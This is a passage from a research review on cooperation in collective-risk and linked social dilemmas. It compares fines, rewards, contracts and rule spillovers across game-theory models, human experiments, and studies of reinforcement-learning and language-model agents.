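
*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) compared fines with rewards in a mathematical model of 50 players who copy successful behaviour. Players met in groups of ten and could each contribute a tenth of their savings. A group needed a minimum number of contributors to be safe. Each group also had a fixed budget, worth a quarter of one player's savings, to divide among contributors as rewards or among free-riders as fines.

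A lone contributor would receive the whole reward budget, two and a half times its contribution. If nine of the ten players contribute, each gets less than 3% of a player's savings. Fines, by contrast, are very small when there are nine free-riders and severe when there is only one.

Rewards lowered the number of contributors needed before cooperation began to spread. Punishment did little to help cooperation start but kept it at a higher level afterwards. Rewards alone worked better when the risk was low, and punishment alone worked slightly better when the risk was high. The best policy was to reward until half the population contributed and then switch to punishment. In earlier models without a threshold, punishment had been more effective than reward.

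The model assumes that the budget already exists, so it leaves out the second-order free-riders who would refuse to pay for it. It also measures how many groups reach the target, not how much the players keep, so a policy can look successful even when the risk is too low to justify the effort.

### One authority or many?

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) included the cost of the sanctioning institution in its model. Players could contribute, free-ride, or contribute and also pay towards a body that fined free-riders. This arrangement is a form of pool punishment. The body could act only if enough players paid for it. The model had two versions, one with a separate body for each group and one with a single body for the whole population.

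Local bodies produced widespread cooperation, mostly when players thought the risk was low, while a global body improved cooperation marginally at best. This may be partly because local bodies are easier to start. Suppose a body needs a quarter of its members to pay, and only a tenth of the population is willing. A global body would never start, but about a third of random groups of four would contain at least one payer, which is enough for a local body to start fining free-riders.

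Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, also found that incentives worked better locally, although in their model the best local scheme used only rewards. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested people in groups of nine, either as a single group or split into three subgroups of three, and reported evidence in favor of the smaller units.

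In these models, users can copy successful strategies from other groups, but each group faces its own disaster. The models therefore fit villages with separate flood banks better than countries that share one atmosphere. If all the groups depended on the same target, a local body could keep its own members contributing and still fail because other groups contributed too little.

### Agreements before the danger arrives

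The pledges in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues are a weak commitment. People can make a stronger one by choosing a program to play for them, if they can't override it partway through. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people who delegated to artificial agents reached the target more often.

A binding contract could also settle who pays. If five players sign to pay 20 units each, and the risk is high, the sixth has a reason to pay the remaining 20 even without signing. Getting the last player to contribute is therefore easier than in the public goods game, where that player gains by staying out. But if the sixth player can convince the others that it will never pay, the five would rather pay 24 each than accept the risk.

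Huynh and colleagues did not test sanctions or contracts, and the other language-model studies of this game that they describe do not appear to have done so, so it is unknown whether either would help such agents. A fine for paying too little would not stop Grok from paying too much. It also might not change Qwen's last move, since a 90% chance of losing everything did not. A contract that collected each player's 20 units at the start would prevent both mistakes, because the agents would have no later payments to decide.

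## Do arrangements carry over to linked dilemmas?

Few groups face only one dilemma. The households that share an irrigation canal may also share a pasture, lend each other money and depend on the same flood bank. Linked dilemmas are two or more social dilemmas with overlapping groups of players, so that conduct or rules in one can affect another. What works in one dilemma can carry over to another in four ways:

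- **Strategic linkage:** players respond in one game to what somebody did in another. For example, neighbours might refuse a loan to a household that never helps to clear the canal.
- **Spillover:** a rule in one game changes behaviour in another game that the rule does not cover.
- **Persistence:** a rule continues to affect behaviour after the group has removed it.
- **Generalisation:** agents apply what they learned in one game, or with one set of partners, to a new game or new partners.

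### How one game can support another

Suppose two players repeatedly play two games, A and B, and after each round there is a 50% chance of another. In A, each player earns 3 more per round if both cooperate than if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 more than by cooperating. In B, the gain from mutual cooperation is 1 per round, and the gain from defecting against a cooperator is 2.

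If there is an even chance of another round after each one, players can expect one more round on average. By the condition for repeated games, the threat to stop cooperating therefore deters defection only if the gain from defecting is no greater than the value of one round of cooperation.

| Games | Gain from defecting | Expected later loss | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 3 | Yes |
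| B alone | 2 | 1 | No |
| A and B linked | 3 | 4 | Yes |

In the last row, a defection in either game ends cooperation in both. A player who defects does best by defecting in both games, which gains 3 but loses 4. Defecting only in B gains 2 and still loses 4. The threat of losing cooperation in A is more than enough to deter defection there, so linking the games allows the same threat to help deter defection in B.

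Linking does not help if there is no excess to use. With two copies of B, a player would gain 4 by defecting and lose only 2. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, describe a similar result for firms. Competing in several markets can help firms collude only if the firms or markets differ enough, or if the firms can't observe each other perfectly.

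Linking also puts more at risk. If a player defects in B by mistake, the players also lose cooperation in A, which is worth three times as much and would have survived without the link.

Mistakes also weaken the threat, because players have less reason to protect cooperation that will probably end anyway. Suppose a mistake ends cooperation with probability m in each round. Players can then expect (1 − m)/(1 + m) later rounds of cooperation instead of one. The threat in A alone still works with m as high as 1/2, but the one in the linked games fails once m exceeds 1/7. Linking the games is also likely to raise m, because players can make mistakes in either game.

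### Learners that discover the link

Players can link games without threatening to end all cooperation. Donahue and colleagues simulated 50 players who began by always defecting, then copied others who earned more and occasionally tried a new strategy at random. Every pair played two donation games with no final round. Helping cost 1 in each game, but it gave the partner 5 in one and 3 in the other. Players reacted only to their partner's last move, and in the unlinked version they could react only to the move in the same game.

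| Version | Cooperation when help is worth 5 | Cooperation when help is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Cooperation could be stable in both of these games without any link, unlike in the example with A and B. The link made cooperation easier for the players to find and keep.

A partner gains 1 by refusing to help, so the player's response must reduce that partner's payoff by at least 1 on average. If the games are unlinked and the partner refused in the less valuable one, the player must withhold help there at least a third of the time (3 × 1/3 = 1). If the games are linked, the player can instead withhold help in the more valuable game a fifth of the time (5 × 1/5 = 1), or combine the two.

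More strategies can therefore sustain cooperation when the games are linked, and players who experiment at random are more likely to find one. It also took more than 18,000 random new strategies to displace one that sustained cooperation in both games when they were linked, compared with about 1,000 when they were unlinked.

When a partner defected in one of the linked games, successful players became less likely to help in either game, but they still forgave some defections. This makes their cooperation less fragile than in the example with A and B, where a single lapse ends all cooperation.

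Donahue and colleagues also let players take their own last move into account. In unlinked games, they found that the strategy Pavlov works only if the benefit of helping is at least twice its cost in every game. In linked games, players came to use a rule called Cooperate if Coordinated. A player following this rule cooperates in every game if both players' last moves matched in each game, and otherwise defects in all of them. The rule requires only that the total benefit be at least twice the total cost. For example, if helping costs 1 in each of two games and the benefits are 5 and 1.5, Pavlov fails in the second game, but the combined benefit of 6.5 exceeds the 4 that the linked rule requires.

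Linking slightly lowered cooperation in games where players only needed to coordinate, and so could already cooperate without repetition.

### People who play two games at once

These simulations suggest that people who share several dilemmas with the same partner should cooperate more. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) tested this with 316 students in the United Kingdom. In each of two games, a student could give up 2 points to help a partner, who gained 4 points in one game and 3 in the other. Some students played only one of the games. Others played both, either with the same partner or with a different partner in each. The table shows how often they cooperated over the first 20 rounds.

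| What the students played | Cooperation when help gives 4 | Cooperation when help gives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One game | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Both games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Both games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Students who played two games cooperated less in both, whether or not they had the same partner. The evidence is less clear for the game in which help gave 3 points. Rossetti and colleagues describe only the drop with the same partner as significant, but the p-values they report (0.056 for the same partner and 0.007 for different partners) suggest the opposite.

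Students who played both games with the same partner linked them. In the more valuable game, they cooperated about 90.5% of the time if their partner had just cooperated in both games, but 64.8% if the partner had cooperated only in that one. The estimated drop was larger in the less valuable game, from about 88% to 45%, when the partner had defected in the more valuable one. When students had a different partner in each game, what happened in one game had little effect on their cooperation in the other.

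People punished defection across games, as the simulated players did, but did not cooperate more as a result. Retaliation can't fully explain the lower cooperation, because cooperation was already lower in the first round, before anyone had a defection to punish, though only two of the four first-round differences were statistically significant. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may see playing two games at once as a different kind of task from playing one.

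In their own simulations, playing with the same partner usually raised cooperation. But it could lower cooperation when players changed their strategy in one game without considering the effect on the other, or when they often repeated the same move in both games out of habit.

A study by Angelovski and colleagues, described in Rossetti and colleagues' review of earlier work, gave more encouraging results. People stood in a circle and shared a separate public good with each neighbour. When contributions returned more in one game than in the other, people cooperated as much as when both games had the higher return. The game with the higher return seems to have raised cooperation in the other.

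### When the wrong partner pays

Strategic linkage directs retaliation at the player who defected, but agents with different partners in different games may retaliate against one partner for another's defection. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models this problem. In each encounter, a player has some chance of treating its current partner as it would have treated its previous one, either because it confuses the two or because it deliberately passes on the treatment it received.

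Suppose C refuses to help B, and B then refuses to help A, who has done nothing wrong. If A plays tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move, A will refuse to help B next time and may also refuse somebody else out of confusion. In the model, a single player who always defected eventually turned every tit-for-tat player into a defector. This happened in every network the researchers tried, however rare the confusion was.

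Forgiveness can stop defection from spreading. Reiter and colleagues tested 15 players who always returned help and forgave a third of refusals, alongside one who always defected. Helping cost 1 and was worth 3. When the players stood in a circle and interacted only with their two neighbours, the forgiving players earned more than the defector as long as confusion between partners affected no more than 85% of encounters. When everyone played with everyone, the limit was 41%. A player with only two partners often meets the same one twice in a row, which leaves fewer chances to confuse the previous partner with the current one.

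Too much forgiveness lets a defector earn more than the other players. Reiter and colleagues found that the most robust amount of forgiveness first rises and then falls as confusion becomes more common. When confusion is frequent, players can no longer stop defection from spreading, so they do better to keep the defector's earnings low.

Overlapping groups also affect the choice of arrangement. In *Institutions and Cooperation in an Ecology of Games*, Smaldino and Lubell (2014) simulated agents that played many public goods games at once, often with some of the same partners. They compared reputation with a limit on group size. Reputation gave cooperators a much larger advantage, but only if news travelled quickly compared with how fast agents moved between groups and if cooperators were already fairly common. Otherwise, the size limit protected cooperators better. The size limit also led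 to cooperation much sooner, because it did not require agents to know what others had done.

### A rule that helps where it does not apply

Many rules cover only part of what a group cares about. A tax office can check wages more easily than cash income, and a manager can check whether employees turn up but not how much they help each other. *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2021) tested whether people who must cooperate in one game also cooperate more in another.

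Groups of four played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, everyone had 20 points and the experimenters doubled the pool. If the other three gave everything, a player would earn 40 by doing the same and 50 by keeping everything. In some groups, one of the games required players to give all 20 points, and anyone who gave less lost their earnings from that game. In other groups, members voted each round on the minimum contribution, and the lowest vote became the rule. The remaining groups had no rule in either game.

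Both kinds of rule greatly increased contributions in the game they covered. They also increased contributions in the other game, where players could still keep everything without a penalty. The increase there was roughly 30% to 40% as large.

The spillover grew over time when players voted, but not when the experimenters set the rule. Groups that voted also raised the minimum gradually, so either the vote or the gradual increase could explain the growth. To separate these explanations, Engl and colleagues imposed the same rising minimum on other groups without a vote, and the spillover again grew over time. They conclude that it grew because the rule became stricter in steps, not because members had chosen it.

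The researchers then removed the rule and had everyone play a single public goods game, first with the same group and then with strangers. People who had played under a rule gave more in both, so the effect persisted at least for a short time. They also expected others to give more and were more willing to match what others gave.

Each session used only one version of the experiment, so in the test with strangers, people who had played under a rule met only strangers who had also played under one. This made the test less demanding, and the results do not show how these players would treat people who had never had such a rule.

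The spillover also had limits. According to the American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021), it came mainly from larger contributions rather than more contributors. In trust games played after the public goods games, people who had played under a rule did not trust each other more. A habit of contributing may carry over to a very similar game without changing how people behave in a different one.

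### When past fines lower cooperation

*Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2024) found that a rule can also have the opposite effect. In the experiment, 46 people played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, usually with a new partner for each game. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Before each game, a computer decided at random whether players would be fined 10 for every round in which they defected.

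Without the fine, each player got 40 if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the cooperator got 12. A defector therefore gained 20 at once and could expect to lose 5 in each of three later rounds, or 15 in total, so the threat of retaliation was not enough to deter a selfish player. With the fine, a defector gained only 10 at once and could expect to lose 45 later, so a selfish player had good reason to cooperate with a partner who would retaliate.

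As expected, people cooperated more in the first round when the current game had a fine. But in the early games, a fine in the previous game lowered cooperation.

| Current game | No fine in the previous game | Fine in the previous game |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 25% | 23% |
| Fine | 54% | 38% |

Galbiati and colleagues attribute this to what people learn about their partners. A partner who cooperates when there is no fine is probably cooperative by nature, while one who cooperates when there is a fine may only be avoiding it. A partner who defects despite a fine is probably very uncooperative.

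For example, suppose a newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to be cooperative or uncooperative. In a cooperative group, 80% of members cooperate without a fine and 95% with one. In an uncooperative group, 20% cooperate without a fine and 60% with one. The table shows the probability the newcomer should assign to the group being cooperative after meeting one member.

| What the member did | Chance that the group is cooperative |
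|---|---|
| Cooperated without a fine | 80% |
| Cooperated with a fine | 61% |
| Defected without a fine | 20% |
| Defected with a fine | 11% |

The experiment showed the same order. After a partner had cooperated in the previous game, people cooperated 69% of the time if that game had no fine and 49% if it had one. After a partner had defected, the corresponding rates were 28% and 15%.

When there is a fine, members of a cooperative group can't tell who would have cooperated anyway, so they don't learn how cooperative the group is. In an uncooperative group, a fine can help members learn faster that others are uncooperative, if enough people defect despite it. This may have happened in the experiment, where people cooperated in only 46% of games with a fine.

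### How both results can be true

A rule can make people more willing to cooperate while making it harder for them to learn who cooperates willingly. Galbiati and colleagues found signs of both effects in the same data. After they accounted for what people had learned from their last five partners, a fine in the previous game raised cooperation by about 5 percentage points. But the estimate was no longer statistically significant when they allowed the effect of past fines to last longer.

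Which effect is larger probably depends on what people can see under the rule. In Engl and colleagues' experiment, players stayed with the same group for 20 rounds and could see what it gave in the unregulated game, so the rule in the other game did not stop them from learning who gave willingly. In Galbiati and colleagues' experiment, people saw a partner either with a fine or without one, then usually changed partners.

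The penalties also differed. Players in the public goods experiment lost all their earnings from the regulated game if they broke the rule, so they had little reason to break it. The fine in the prisoner's dilemma was milder, and many people defected anyway. People who often see a rule broken may conclude that others are selfish, even if the rule increases cooperation while it is in force.

The comparison groups matter too. Engl and colleagues compared people who had played under a rule with people who had played 20 rounds without one, long enough for free-riding to make them pessimistic. Galbiati and colleagues compared people who had played only one earlier game with a fine with people who had played one without, when players still knew little about each other.

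The two experiments suggest that a group that plans to remove a rule should first let members see how others behave without it. For example, it could suspend the rule for small decisions, so that free-riding does little harm while members learn whom they can trust. Neither experiment tested this.

### New partners in a familiar game

Agents that cooperate after training together may not cooperate with agents they didn't train with. They may have learned to take turns in a particular order, or to punish what their own group dislikes, as agents with the Classifier Norm Model do. A new partner may expect a different order or punish different behavior.

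The Melting Pot benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents tests this directly. *Melting Pot 2.0* explains that researchers first let agents become familiar with a game, then test them in social situations they did not meet in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 such scenarios. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the unfamiliar partners too, so they could create many scenarios without writing each partner's behaviour by hand.

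Agents that have learned to share the cleaning in Cleanup might meet partners that never clean. If they keep cleaning, the partners can exploit them, but if they all stop, the apples stop growing. An agent's score with its training partners does not show whether it would keep cleaning or stop.

Because *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) assumes that agents already know the game, a good result would not show that they can cooperate in a different dilemma. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends the study of generalisation to language-model agents, using a contest in which researchers entered agents for situations where the agents' interests partly conflict.

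Unfamiliar partners can also cause problems for language models that have not trained together. In the collective-risk dilemma, a single Qwen agent made most groups of Gemini agents miss their target.

### Lessons from one game to the next

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), language models carried lessons from simple games into a harder one. The final game was a ten-round public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Players could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Each group contained Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

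Before the final game, some groups played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the records and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' instructions for the next game. Other groups played the same games in random order, played only the short public goods game first, or went straight to the final game.

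| Preparation | Average earnings in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game | 199.0 |
| All three games in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games from simple to complex | 153.6 |

The full course lowered earnings by 27.4%. If all four players had kept their tokens and never punished anyone, each would have earned 200, which is more than agents earned after the full course. Agents without preparation earned only slightly more than 200, while full cooperation would have earned them 320.

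The lessons seem to have caused the damage. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the same sequence of games but replaced the lessons with general advice, such as to consider the options carefully, agents earned 251.1. They also classified the agents' written reasoning. Agents expected others to defect because of earlier games in 62% of cases with the original lessons, but in less than 5% with the general advice.

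The early games lasted only three rounds and the agents knew when they would end, so a selfish player had good reason to defect. The agents then applied the lesson to defect to a longer game with punishment. This game also had a known final round, so selfish players who reason perfectly would defect there too. But agents without that lesson cooperated more and earned more, so it was a poor guide to how their partners would play.

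These results show the effect of only one set of lessons, so they don't establish the effect of learning from earlier games in general. Lessons written after games in which cooperation succeeded might help. The models are also from 2024. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test with what appears to be the same final game and no preparation, agents earned an average of 184.4 instead of 211.7.

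Communication worked much better in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each agent earned 10 if all four hunted the stag, but if anyone hunted a hare, the stag hunters earned nothing and the hare hunters earned 3 each. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication, but cooperation rose to 96.7% when each agent could first send the others a single word.

The benefit did not fully carry over to the public goods game with punishment, where one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents that signalled they were willing to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. A credible message is enough in Stag Hunt because an agent that expects the others to cooperate earns most by cooperating too, whereas in the public goods game a free-rider can learn from the same message that there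 will be contributions to exploit.

When the multiplier was 4 instead of 1.6, agents that could communicate contributed everything. But with four players, that multiplier removes the social dilemma, because each player gets back exactly one token for every token they contribute.

### Which parts of a fine or contract can move

Madmoun and Lahlou introduced punishment only in the final game, so their experiment does not show whether agents that have learned to use sanctions in one dilemma would use them well in another. The arithmetic of fines and contracts suggests that reusing the exact terms in another dilemma would often fail.

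A fine that is just large enough for the four-player public goods game is too small for a group of 100, because free-riding gains more there. Similarly, a contract that shares a third of all earnings is enough in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but a player in the four-player public goods game would still lose about 0.27 for every token it gave.

Terms that name particular actions are even harder to carry over to another dilemma. A contract that pays agents for cleaning the river in Cleanup would not work in Harvest because there is no river to clean.

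The procedure for making an agreement can carry over to a new dilemma more easily than the agreement's terms, because agents that know how to propose, vote on and accept a contract can write new terms for each dilemma. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did this successfully in four different games. But the models wrote the terms for each game separately, so the results don't show that practice in one dilemma improves the contracts agents write for the next.
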